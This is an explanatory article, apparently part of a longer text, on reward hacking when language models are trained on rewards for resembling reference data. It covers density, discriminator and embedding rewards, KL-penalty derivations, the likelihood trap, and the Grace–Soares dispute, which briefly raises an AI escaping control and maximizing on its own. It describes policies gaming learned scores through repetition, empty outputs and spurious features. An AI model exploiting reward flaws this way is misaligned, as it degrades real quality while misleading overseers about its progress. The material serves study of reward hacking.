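# Reward hacking when models are rewarded for resembling reference data

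## What it means to reward resemblance to reference data

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, receives a numerical score called the reward, and changes so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers often can't write down a formula for a good output, so they reward the model for outputs that resemble good examples, such as human writing, recorded movement, real photographs, or the answers of a stronger model. These examples are the reference data, and a reward that rises with likeness to them is a resemblance reward. Its main hazard is reward hacking, in which training raises the reward while lowering the quality it is meant to measure. For example, text may become bland or repetitive, or fill up with quirks that happen to score well.

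Researchers call the model in training the policy, because it is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with a thermostat. The situation is the room's temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. The thermostat switches at random at first, but over many attempts it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold. For a language model, an episode usually has only one step. The prompt is the situation, the whole response counts as one action, and the episode ends after the response receives a single score.

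A language model also starts out with abilities worth keeping, so developers usually subtract a charge for drifting away from the starting model. They measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions P and Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) )

The sum runs over all possible outputs y. It is zero when P and Q agree, and large when P often produces outputs that Q almost never produces. Training then maximises the average reward minus β · KL(policy ‖ starting model), where a larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model.

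Rewarding resemblance to reference data gives developers a way to train models on tasks where software can't check the answer. Much of the recent progress in language models' reasoning came from tasks where it can, such as mathematics and programming. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov point out in *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) that analytical writing, open-ended research and financial analysis offer no such check. Developers could train a reward model on people's preferences between outputs, but collecting preferences is slow and expensive, whereas expert demonstrations, such as highly upvoted Stack Exchange answers, are plentiful.

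Developers can also use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to copy the demonstrations word by word. Cai and colleagues see two drawbacks. During fine-tuning the model always continues an expert's text, but in use it has to continue its own, including any errors. Supervised fine-tuning also does less than reinforcement learning to bring out step-by-step reasoning. With a resemblance reward, the policy trains on its own outputs, which are scored against the demonstrations.

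The same approach is also used with data other than expert prose. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to train a small model on the answers of a proprietary model whose internal probabilities are unavailable. *UniMo* (2026), which generates human motion from text descriptions, includes a reward for similarity between the generated motion and a recorded one.

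### Three ways to score a restaurant review

Suppose a developer has a large file of short restaurant reviews by real diners. Each review has a prompt with the facts of the visit, such as "Greek restaurant, dinner for two, slow service". The developer wants a policy that turns such prompts into reviews like those in the file. We can call the prompt x, the policy's review y, and the human review of the same visit h.

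**Probability under a language model.** The developer can train a separate language model p on the file and reward the policy for writing what p finds likely. This is a density reward:

r(x, y) = log p(y | x)

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. The probability of a whole review is the product of these probabilities, and its log-probability is the sum of their logarithms. Ten tokens with probability 1/2 each give a log-probability of about −6.9, and ten with probability 1/20 each give about −30. Since every extra token lowers the sum, many systems use the average per token instead. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative of this average, so it carries the same information on another scale. It is 2 in the first example and 20 in the second. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain at each step as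 if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens. A review that reads "Great food and friendly service, will be back" has low perplexity, while "The lamb was dry, but the owner noticed and brought a second plate" has higher perplexity.

**A discriminator's verdict.** A discriminator is a classifier that learns to tell the human reviews from the policy's own. Its output D(x, y) is the probability that y came from the human file, and a common reward is

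r(x, y) = log D(x, y)

Some systems use a binary reward. In the basic form of Cai and colleagues' method, the policy gets 1 when a critic model labels its answer "expert" and 0 otherwise. The idea goes back to generative adversarial imitation learning, a 2016 method for copying expert behaviour.

A discriminator's score depends on the policy as well as on the reference data. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) derives the ideal score for a discriminator trained to score a teacher's answers above a student's. It is log( τ(y | x) / q(y | x) ) plus a constant for each prompt, where τ is the probability of y under the teacher and q is its probability under the student outputs used for comparison. Suppose the teacher is a population of diners writing reviews. Ignoring the constant, a review that diners and the policy write equally often scores 0, and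 one that diners write ten times as often as the policy scores log 10, about 2.3. A stock phrase therefore loses its advantage once the policy uses it as often as people do, provided the discriminator has adjusted to the policy's current outputs.

**Closeness in an embedding space.** An encoder is a network that turns a text or image into a list of numbers, its embedding, so that items with similar content get similar lists. The developer can embed the policy's review and the human one and take the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

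r(x, y) = cos( e(y), e(h) ) = e(y) · e(h) / ( ‖e(y)‖ ‖e(h)‖ )

This cosine similarity is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In practice, the raw values tend to bunch together. In *Shaping Explanations*, Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025) trained a model to explain the answers to Italian medical-school entrance questions and rewarded it for similarity to a tutor's explanation. The explanations' embeddings were so alike that the team took each output's similarity to the tutor's explanation, subtracted its similarity to the dataset's average embedding, and multiplied the difference by four to spread the rewards between 0 and 1.

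### When a reward is hackable

None of these formulas mentions whether the review is accurate or helps anyone choose a restaurant. Call a score for what the developer really wants the true reward. Let M(π) be the average measured reward of a policy π and T(π) its average true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition: the two rewards form a hackable pair if there are policies π₁ and π₂ such that

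M(π₁) < M(π₂) and T(π₁) > T(π₂)

so that moving from π₁ to π₂ looks like progress and is a loss. Let π₁ write varied, specific reviews and let π₂ answer every prompt with "Great food and friendly service, will be back". A density reward can easily rank π₂ higher. The definition remains in use for language models; Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, state it with averages over prompts and responses, as here.

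Leaving something out of a reward does not always make it hackable. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to its owner. If the measured reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the other two. If it counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists among fixed cleaning plans. A reversal does exist if the robot can choose at random. If it tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic or nothing at all, it averages 0.5 on both rewards, while a policy of cleaning only the kitchen gets a measured reward of 0 and a true reward of 1.

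Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all policies, including random ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. Language models sample their words at random, so the result suggests that any resemblance reward that is an imperfect proxy for quality can be hacked.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. The definition counts reversals that would never come up in training, and the researchers who proposed it call it "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. Pappone and colleagues report that after 1,000 training steps with the embedding reward, three language-model judges gave their model a rating of 1554, against 1467 for the baseline, which corresponds to winning roughly 62% of head-to-head comparisons. The model was also rewarded for correct answers and proper format,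 and restrained by a KL penalty, so the similarity reward was not solely responsible for the result. The team still warns that a policy could game the reward in unforeseen ways.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a later definition that is closer to what experimenters can observe. It starts with a base policy, such as the review model after supervised fine-tuning, and requires the measured reward to correlate with the true one on that policy's ordinary behaviour. This excludes rewards that were unrelated to the true one from the start. Hacking has occurred if optimising the measured reward leaves the true reward below the base policy's level. A density reward plausibly passes the correlation test for reviews, since garbled text gets low probability. Whether hacking follows depends on how the true reward changes once the policy moves away from ordinary reviews.

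### Errors of the objective and errors of the measure

Resemblance rewards can fail through an error of the objective or an error of the measure. A failure is an error of the objective if it would remain even if the learned score were replaced with the exact quantity it estimates, such as the true probability that a diner would write a given review. If the failure would disappear, it is an error of the measure.

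Even when its probabilities are accurate, the density reward has a flawed objective, because the highest-scoring output is not what an imitator would typically produce. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof for the choice of a single token. The expected reward is a weighted average of fixed log-probabilities, so the best policy always chooses the token with the largest one. A faithful imitator of the review file would open with "Great food" about as often as diners do, while the reward-maximising policy would use the most likely opening every time.

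Wang and colleagues call the resulting drift towards predictable, templated writing "triviality bias". Whether it counts as reward hacking depends on what the true reward includes. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way, language-model judges scored it above its fine-tuned starting point on eight of nine writing measures, even though optimising for probability tends to reduce variety. A developer who wants one decent review might be content with such a model, but a developer who wants ten thousand reviews that differ as human reviews do would not be.

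Errors of the measure arise because p, D and e are trained networks, which are reliable mainly on inputs like their training data. Optimisation moves the policy away from such inputs. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes strong optimisation as pushing outputs into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where superficial features dominate the score. Better data or a better network can help with these errors, but not with an error of the objective. To address that, the developer has to change the formula or limit how hard the policy optimises it.

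In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) identified three causes of misassigned reward: annotation noise, naturally occurring spurious correlation, and covariate shift, where the policy's outputs differ from the data used to train the reward. Most of their rewards predicted human judgements rather than resemblance, but the same causes apply to any learned score. To isolate each cause, they trained small models to complete partly filled Sudoku grids and rewarded them with a classifier's estimate of whether the finished grid was valid.

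| Cause | Flaw in the classifier's training data | Classifier's test accuracy | Outcome of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotation noise | 500 of the 500,000 "valid" grids were invalid, and all 500 ended in 7 | 99.3% | Under 15% of outputs valid |
| Spurious correlation | 99.9% of invalid grids had a repeated number among the last nine | 99.9% | 92.8% of outputs without such a repeat invalid |
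| Covariate shift | Every grid ended in 1 | 96.5% | Under 10% of outputs valid |

In the annotation-noise experiment, the policy soon ended about 85% of its grids in 7, and its average reward rose above 0.8. A model trained to imitate the same "valid" grids, mistakes included, succeeded 74.7% of the time, so the 500 bad examples did it little harm, but they ruined the policy trained for reward. The equivalent for the review model would be a batch of machine-written spam among the human reviews.

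A scorer can learn spurious correlations even if nobody has made a mistake. In a translation experiment, Pang and colleagues trained a scorer on experts' error markings. The experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses as error-free, and after training, more than three quarters of the policy's translations contained an ellipsis. A discriminator faces this problem from the start, because its labels record who wrote a text, not how good it is. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that labelling all expert text positive and all policy text negative encourages the classifier to separate the two by style instead of by reasoning quality.

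Covariate shift is hard to avoid because the policy changes with every update. The Sudoku classifier, trained on grids that ended in 1, wrongly accepted 1 in 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1 and 659 in 1,000 that ended in another digit. Pang and colleagues found the same weakness in BLEURT, a learned metric that scores a translation against a human reference. Only 58 of the 247,157 translations in its training data were highly repetitive, with over 40% of their three-word sequences repeated. The policy's long, highly repetitive translations averaged 42.7 on BLEURT, compared with 42.3 for long translations with little repetition. Repetition grew during training, even in runs with a large KL penalty.

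## Matching a distribution and maximising a score

A density reward encourages a model to always write the most likely review rather than to write reviews as varied as the diners' own.

### Four possible reviews

Suppose diners answer a prompt in only four ways, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The developer knows these probabilities exactly, so there is no measurement error. The reward for each answer is the natural logarithm of its probability, which is −0.92 for A, −1.20 for B, −1.61 for C and −2.30 for D.

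A policy that always writes A, which we can call the repeater, earns −0.92. A perfect imitator, which writes each review as often as diners do, earns

0.4 × (−0.92) + 0.3 × (−1.20) + 0.2 × (−1.61) + 0.1 × (−2.30) = −1.28

So the repeater gets the higher reward. The imitator gets less whenever it writes B, C or D, even though diners write one of those 60% of the time. As in the single-token proof above, no policy can do better than the repeater.

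The developer can fix this by also paying the policy for variety. The usual measure of variety is entropy:

H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y)

It is 0 for the repeater and reaches its maximum, log 4 or about 1.39, for a policy that picks among the four reviews evenly. Adding it to the average reward gives

Σ π(y) log p(y) + H(π) = −Σ π(y) log( π(y) / p(y) ) = −KL(π ‖ p)

where p is the diners' distribution. Since the KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree, the imitator is now the only best policy. It scores 0, the repeater still scores −0.92, and the even-handed policy scores −0.12.

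The entropy term works because it adds −log π(y) to the reward for each review, and this amount shrinks as the policy writes that review more often. When the policy writes A 40% of the time, A gets −0.92 from the density reward and +0.92 from the entropy term, which sum to zero. The terms for B, C and D also sum to zero at the diners' frequencies, so the policy gains nothing by shifting from one review to another.

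### The best policy under a penalty

For language models, developers more often use the KL penalty, and the best policy under it has a simple formula. Write π₀ for the starting model and r(y) for the reward. The objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = β Σ π(y) log( π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / π(y) )

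The quantities π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, Z, turns them into a probability distribution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy does not affect Z, so the best policy is the one that makes the KL divergence zero by matching π* exactly. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof line by line. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same formula with calculus and notes that it holds whether the reward comes from human preferences or automatic correctness checks.

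The best policy is therefore a reweighted version of the starting model. If one output has a reward one unit higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of exp(1/β). This factor is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

An entropy bonus is the special case of a divergence penalty in which the starting model gives every output the same probability (*Exponential families from a single KL identity*, 2026). With N possible outputs, the divergence from that uniform model is log N − H(π), so penalising it rewards entropy. If the bonus has weight β, the optimum is proportional to exp(r(y)/β), which for a log-probability reward is p(y) raised to the power 1/β. A weight of 1 therefore reproduces the diners' distribution, but other weights do not. A weight of 2 flattens it to 0.33, 0.28, 0.23 and 0.16, and a weight of 0.5 squares the probabilities before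 rescaling them.

According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007) independently found the exponential formula in control theory, Ziebart (2010) derived it for entropy bonuses, and researchers fine-tuning language models later largely rediscovered it.

### Why the penalty does not restore the data

A KL penalty might seem to protect variety as well as an entropy bonus does, especially if the starting model is already a good imitator. Suppose it is a perfect one, so that π₀ = p, and the reward is log p(y). Then exp(r(y)/β) is p(y) to the power 1/β, and the optimum is

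π*(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + 1/β)

With β = 1 this is the squared distribution. The squares of the four probabilities are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.30. Dividing by that total gives about 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03. The probability of A rises while those of C and D fall, and D turns up only a third as often as it does among diners.

The table compares the three policies under three objectives. The entropy bonus has weight 1, and the KL penalty has β = 1 with the diners' distribution as its starting model.

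| Policy | Log-probability alone | With entropy bonus | With KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeater (1, 0, 0, 0) | **−0.92** | −0.92 | −1.83 |
| Squared (0.53, 0.30, 0.13, 0.03) | −1.14 | −0.06 | **−1.20** |
| Imitator (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | −1.28 | **0** | −1.28 |

The penalty drops the repeater from first place to last, but training still moves the policy away from a perfect starting point.

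A larger β reduces the sharpening but doesn't remove it. At β = 10 the optimum is about 0.41, 0.30, 0.19 and 0.09, while at β = 0.1 the policy writes A 96% of the time. The exponent 1 + 1/β reaches 1 only as β grows without limit, when the policy can't change, so in this example the developer would have done better not to train.

The effect of even mild sharpening grows with the length of the text. Take the two ten-token texts used earlier to explain perplexity, with token probabilities of 1/2 and 1/20. A perfect imitator produces the predictable text ten billion times as often as the other. With β = 10, the exponent is 1.1 and the ratio rises to a hundred billion. Averaging the reward over tokens reduces the sharpening. For ten-token texts, it has the same effect as making β ten times larger.

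*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) helps explain why this happens. Bayesian inference multiplies a prior distribution by the strength of new evidence and rescales the result. The formula for π* has the same form, with the starting model as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence. When the starting model already matches the data and the reward is the data's log-probability, the evidence repeats what is already in the prior. The policy becomes overconfident, as a person would after reading one newspaper report twice and counting it as two.

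The formula also shows which reward would recover the data. For π* to equal p, the reward has to be

r(y) = β log( p(y) / π₀(y) )

The fraction is a density ratio, and its logarithm is the score an ideal discriminator would give when telling human reviews apart from the starting model's. If the starting model already imitates human reviews perfectly, the reward is zero everywhere and training changes nothing.

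The penalty is still needed, because maximising a fixed density ratio fails too. Suppose the starting model follows the squared distribution. Diners then write A 0.75 times as often as the model does, B equally often, C 1.5 times as often and D 3 times as often. Without a penalty, the best policy for this reward would write D every time, even though diners write D least often. Maximising any fixed score alone drives the policy to the highest-scoring review, which may be the most common one or the one the starting model most underproduces relative to diners.

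### The dispute over the most face-like face

A dispute about AI risk also centred on the difference between sampling and maximising. It began with Katja Grace's essay *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), which looked for gaps in the argument that superhuman AI would probably lead to catastrophe. Part of that argument holds that human values are fragile, so a system with nearly the right values could still produce a worthless future.

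The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had illustrated the fragility of human values with a system that valued everything people value except relief from boredom, and so might fill the future with endless repeats of one excellent moment. Grace replied that omitting a whole component of human values is a very large error, and that it tells us little about the smaller errors of a system trained on many examples. By the same standard, faces would be fragile too, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet image models rarely leave out the nose.

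Her case rests on three premises:

1. Image models learn what faces look like from examples, and their errors are small.
2. AI systems could learn human values from examples with similarly small errors.
3. Values that differ slightly from a person's own can still lead to a future that the person would consider good.

To support the premise about faces, Grace pointed to thispersondoesnotexist.com, a website that shows computer-generated portraits. She included eight of its pictures without choosing the best, and wrote that almost none of the site's faces had an obviously abnormal shape. She once saw a face made of neon green goo, but guessed that developers could make such failures very rare.

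The argument from faces to values depends on where errors come from. A child drawing a face from memory may leave out the nose, just as a person listing human values from memory may leave out boredom. A system that learns from many examples makes different mistakes, and more data reduces them. Grace also suggested that people learn many of their values from examples, so machines' learning errors might be no larger than the ordinary differences between people.

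Those differences are also her main support for the idea that small errors are tolerable. People disagree about values, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how their reflection went, so a range of values is acceptable. Grace said she could not describe a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic. She made an exception for a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended values, since its real ones could be almost anything.

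Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, replied on Twitter by asking what happens when someone requests "the faciest possible thing" from such a model. He pointed out that the supposedly most face-like images are monstrosities. By analogy, the world that a learned model of human values rates highest might also be monstrous.

Soares disputes the step from learning values to acting on them well, not the premise about generated faces. If a system uses its learned values as a score and searches for the highest-scoring world, typical outputs are poor evidence of what the search will find.

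### What "most face-like" could mean

One commenter objected that the request was ambiguous and tried a version of it with StyleGAN2-ADA, an image generator that turns a list of random numbers into a picture. The generator produced an ordinary human face from the most probable list, which is all zeros.

That result doesn't address Soares's point if he meant the image that a face detector scores highest. The most probable input to a generator need not produce its most probable picture, let alone the picture that a separate detector scores highest. In a later podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, one of the hosts said that animal classifiers label ordinary photographs well, but that searching for the most dog-like image tends to produce strange, hallucinatory pictures. Neither side of the dispute seriously defended maximising a detector's score as a way to make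 faces.

Some of Grace's defenders argued that Soares had attacked a procedure nobody uses, which is to search for the image with the highest face score. Generators instead draw samples from a distribution they have learned. Many modern ones are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. Giving such a model more computing power makes its pictures more realistic, and it never searches for the highest face score. On this view, Soares's monstrosities come from a bad method of making images and are little evidence of how well the model has learned faces.

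Critics answered that people avoid the method because it fails, and that the example was meant to show this. A generator only has to produce typical faces, but a system that makes plans has to compare outcomes and pick good ones, so it needs a score that stays accurate while the system searches for high values. Such a score is much harder to get right than a model of typical cases, because the search favours plans whose scores are mistakenly high. In the terms used for rewards, this is an error of the measure.

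This objection is strong if AI systems will plan by maximising a score, but Grace had questioned that assumption earlier in her essay. She argued that a system can reliably achieve something without pursuing it by every available means. It might try to make Walmart profitable as a person would, using forecasts and business plans, and never consider manipulating everybody's brains. Employers often prefer staff who stick to a predictable role, and buyers of AI may feel the same. In the interview she compared a learned system to a genie that watches someone make many good trips to a café and then does the same again. She also acknowledged that there are economic reasons to build systems that pursue goals, and that a system imitating people might imitate their attempts to become more goal-directed.

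### Guidance and the price of typicality

Classifier guidance lies between sampling and maximising. An image model supplies realistic pictures, and a separate classifier steers them towards a label such as "face". In idealised form, the result follows

p(image) × c(face | image)^w

where c is the classifier's probability and w is the strength of the steering. This is the optimum under a KL penalty again, with the image model as the starting model, log c as the reward and β equal to 1/w. With w = 1 and an accurate classifier, the formula gives the ordinary distribution of face pictures. With a very large w, the classifier's favourite images take over.

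Defenders of Grace's analogy saw guidance as a model for safe planning. One component would generate realistic plans, another would judge their results, and the system would sample plans that are both realistic and good. If the judging component were too weak, they argued, the system would typically produce a realistic picture of the wrong thing, such as a corpse when the request was for a happy person, rather than a nightmare face. In a plan, that kind of failure is still serious and hard to spot.

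The critics replied that guidance avoids monstrosities by trading quality for typicality. Faces are common in the image model's training data, so little quality is lost when generating them. One critic predicted that a model trained on every kind of picture except faces would struggle to produce a good face, however well the classifier steered it, and an excellent plan may be just as unusual compared with a model's training data.

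The formula for π* shows how severe this trade-off can be. Suppose a starting model produces an excellent plan once in a million attempts, and the plan scores 1 while ordinary plans score 0. For the policy to choose it half the time, exp(1/β) has to be about a million, so β has to fall to about 0.072. Now suppose the scoring model also gives 1 to a hundred bad plans, each as rare as the excellent one. Their probabilities grow by the same factor, so the policy produces a hundred bad plans for every excellent one, whatever the value of β. A strong penalty keeps all of these plans rare, and weakening it makes the bad ones more common along with the good one.

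Grace's defenders answered part of this by suggesting that developers can retrain the generating model on its own plans, so that useful but unusual plans become less rare, and retrain the scoring model alongside it. Retraining the generating model reduces the steering needed, but retraining the scoring model helps only if someone can recognise the bad plans and label them correctly.

People can judge a portrait almost perfectly by looking at it, but critics pointed out that they can't judge a complex plan as reliably, since a bad outcome may be made to look good. Mistakes in decisions can also do more harm. If one portrait in a million is grotesque, the developer can discard it and learn from the mistake, but one bad decision in a million could be disastrous if the system making it has enough power.

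In the interview, Grace said she was somewhat confused by the argument about maximally face-like images. She reasoned that if the maximised output looks wrong and another looks right, people will probably use the one that looks right. The host suggested that this protection could disappear if a powerful system escaped control and began to maximise for itself. Grace agreed that this would be concerning.

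Her answer works for a developer choosing among finished pictures. But in reinforcement learning on a resemblance reward, every update moves the policy towards higher scores before anyone picks an output. A developer who dislikes the result can still return to an earlier version of the policy if the problem is visible in the outputs. The developer could not see the repeater's lack of variety in any single review.

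## Rewards for being probable under a model of the data

In the example with four reviews, the output with the highest density reward was at least a review that diners often write. But most real outputs are long sequences of words, video frames or pixels, and the most probable long sequence may never appear in the data.

### Probable, typical and ordinary

The most probable outcome can be misleading. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. If someone tosses it 100 times, the most probable sequence is 100 heads, because heads is the likelier result of every toss. Yet most people would expect about 60 heads and would be very surprised by 100.

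The information content of a result is −log₂ of its probability, in bits, so less probable results carry more bits. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, a head carries 0.737 bits and a tail carries 1.322. A sequence of 100 heads carries 73.7 bits, and any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails carries 97.1. The all-heads sequence is about 11 million times as probable as any one of these mixed sequences, but there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ sequences with exactly 60 heads and only one with 100 heads. About 97% of the time, 100 flips give between 50 and 70 heads, and the sequence carries between 91 and 103 bits.

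The typical set collects the sequences whose information content is close to this average. For a sequence y of n tosses, the condition is

| −(1/n) log₂ p(y) − H | < ε

where H is the entropy per toss, here 0.971 bits, and ε is a small tolerance. As n grows, the typical set comes to hold nearly all the probability, however small the tolerance. The all-heads sequence averages 0.737 bits per toss, so it lies outside the set for any tolerance below 0.23.

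A sequence can belong to the typical set and still look strange. If a coin with a 60% chance of heads lands heads 60 times in a row and then tails 40 times in a row, the sequence carries 97.1 bits, which is exactly the entropy of 100 flips, but anyone watching would suspect a trick.

| Sequence | Bits | Most probable? | In the typical set? | Looks ordinary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 heads | 73.7 | Yes | No | No |
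| 60 heads, then 40 tails | 97.1 | No | Yes | No |
| 60 heads and 40 tails, well mixed | 97.1 | No | Yes | Yes |

A density reward is highest for the sequence in the top row, but a developer who wants realistic output would prefer sequences like the one in the bottom row.

The same gap appears with continuous data such as images. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, give the example of a standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in a 28 by 28 image. Each sample consists of 784 independent numbers drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The density is highest at the point where every number is zero. A sample's squared distance from that point is the sum of 784 squares, each averaging 1, so the distance is about √784, or 28. Nearly all samples lie between 26 and 30 units away. The density at the centre is about 10¹⁷⁰ times the density 28 units out, but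 the region near the centre has so little volume that samples practically never land there.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) give the example of a Gaussian centred on a plain grey image in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. That image is the most probable one, but samples from the Gaussian almost never look like it.

The size of the gap depends on how predictable the data are. If the coin landed heads 999 times in 1,000, then 100 tosses would all land heads about 90% of the time. A density reward is therefore riskier where good outputs vary widely, as restaurant reviews do, than where there is nearly always one right thing to do.

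### How people rate highly probable text

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, measured how the quality of text changes with its probability under a language model. They gave the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 the first 20 words of a text and had it write exactly 30 more tokens. They picked 100 continuations covering a wide range of log-probabilities, and 146 crowdworkers rated them on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality".

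Ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58 (about −1.9 per token, or a perplexity of about 7) and then fell. Zhang and colleagues call this decline the likelihood trap. One of their prompts was a complaint about a company's phone menu. A continuation with a log-probability of −229 was gibberish that included pieces of an email address, and one at −86 carried on the complaint sensibly. At −23, the model wrote a few words and then copied the prompt.

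The exact turning point is unlikely to carry over to other models, since it comes from one model and 100 texts. The raters also agreed only weakly. Their preferences between pairs of texts scored about 0.20 for agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Fewer than 0.5% of GPT-2's own samples had log-probabilities above the turning point. This is the most worrying result for a developer considering a density reward, because someone who checked the reward on ordinary samples would find that higher scores went with better text. The problem would appear only after training had pushed the policy into a region that the check had barely covered.

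Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, propose the expected information hypothesis to explain why quality peaks at intermediate probability. Under this hypothesis, text seems human when its information content is close to the average for natural text. Text with much less information is dull, and text with much more is hard to follow.

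They tested this on stories generated by a version of GPT-2 and news summaries generated by BART. For each task, they used several methods to generate text, some that search for probable text and others that sample at random. Five annotators rated 200 examples per method and task. They estimated the expected information for each prompt by averaging the information content of 100 random samples from the model.

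Human-written texts and the best-rated model texts clustered around this average, while the worst-rated texts tended to carry much less information, meaning they were too probable. Texts within one standard deviation of the average had significantly higher mean ratings than texts outside it. The pattern held when the team divided information by length, so short texts alone did not explain it.

These results support the hypothesis more firmly for text that is too predictable than for text that is not predictable enough, because several of the methods, including greedy search and beam search, are designed to find probable text. The study also compares only existing texts, so it doesn't test whether training a policy to match the average would improve its writing.

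The idea of a typical set also applies less exactly to text than to coin flips. The theorem that the typical set holds nearly all the probability assumes an endless process whose rules never change and which can always return to every symbol. Standard language models break these assumptions, partly because texts end. Meister and colleagues therefore treat the typical set as a helpful analogy and rely on the ratings as evidence.

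Part of the likelihood trap may come from errors in the model's probabilities. According to Zhang and colleagues, Ott and colleagues (2018) blamed poor examples in the training data and avoided the trap by training on a much smaller, carefully checked dataset. Better data can't fully solve the problem, though, because in the coin example the probabilities were exact and the most probable sequence was still 100 heads.

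### Short texts and repeated texts

A density reward that sums log-probability over tokens favours short texts, because each extra token lowers the sum. If one diner in 1,000 submits an empty review, the empty review has a log-probability of −6.9. A review of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 1/2, has a log-probability of −13.9, so the empty review gets a much higher reward.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found that, in practice, the most probable output of a translation model is often the empty string. Both papers by Meister and colleagues cite this finding.

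Averaging the log-probability over tokens removes the advantage of short texts but rewards repetition. Suppose a review begins with an unusual ten-token sentence with a perplexity of 20, and the policy then repeats the sentence nine times. The model can predict the copies from the first sentence, so suppose it gives each repeated token a probability of 0.9. The average log-probability rises from −3.0 to −0.39, and perplexity falls from 20 to about 1.5. The summed log-probability falls from −30.0 to −39.4, so the repetition increases the reward only when log-probability is averaged.

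Real language models make this reward even easier to exploit. Meister and colleagues cite work by Holtzman and colleagues (2020) showing that a repeated passage often becomes more probable with each repetition. One explanation is that each new copy gives the reader less information than the last.

Fixing the output length prevents empty outputs but not repetition. When Zhang and colleagues required every continuation to be exactly 30 tokens long, GPT-2's most probable continuations still copied the prompt.

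### Image models that prefer other images

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that image models can assign higher likelihood to pictures from an unrelated dataset than to their own training data. They trained Glow, a model that computes exact densities, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They tested it on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The table gives the results in bits per dimension, where lower means more likely.

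| Training data | Likelihood of training images | Likelihood of new images from the same set | Likelihood of images from another set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN, house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST, handwritten digits) |

Each CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so a gap of about 1.1 bits per number adds up to roughly 3,300 bits per picture. The whole distribution shifted, not just a few odd images. PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders showed the same effect. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher probability to pictures of animals and vehicles than to house numbers.

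The models didn't generate the images they scored so highly. In their later paper, Nalisnick and colleagues point out that samples from the CIFAR-10 model never look like house numbers. Of the images they tried on the clothing model, a completely black one had the highest density, but the model never produced one. They suggest that these images are like the centre of the Gaussian, with high density but almost no volume around them.

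A policy rewarded with the CIFAR-10 model's density could therefore score better by drawing house numbers than by drawing horses. It might also find stranger images. Choi and colleagues warn that small, deliberate changes to an input can raise a model's likelihood to extreme values without making the picture realistic, and training a policy is a similar search for high scores.

### Densities depend on the units

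Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that high density would be a poor sign of normality even if the model were perfect, because density depends on how one chooses to represent the data.

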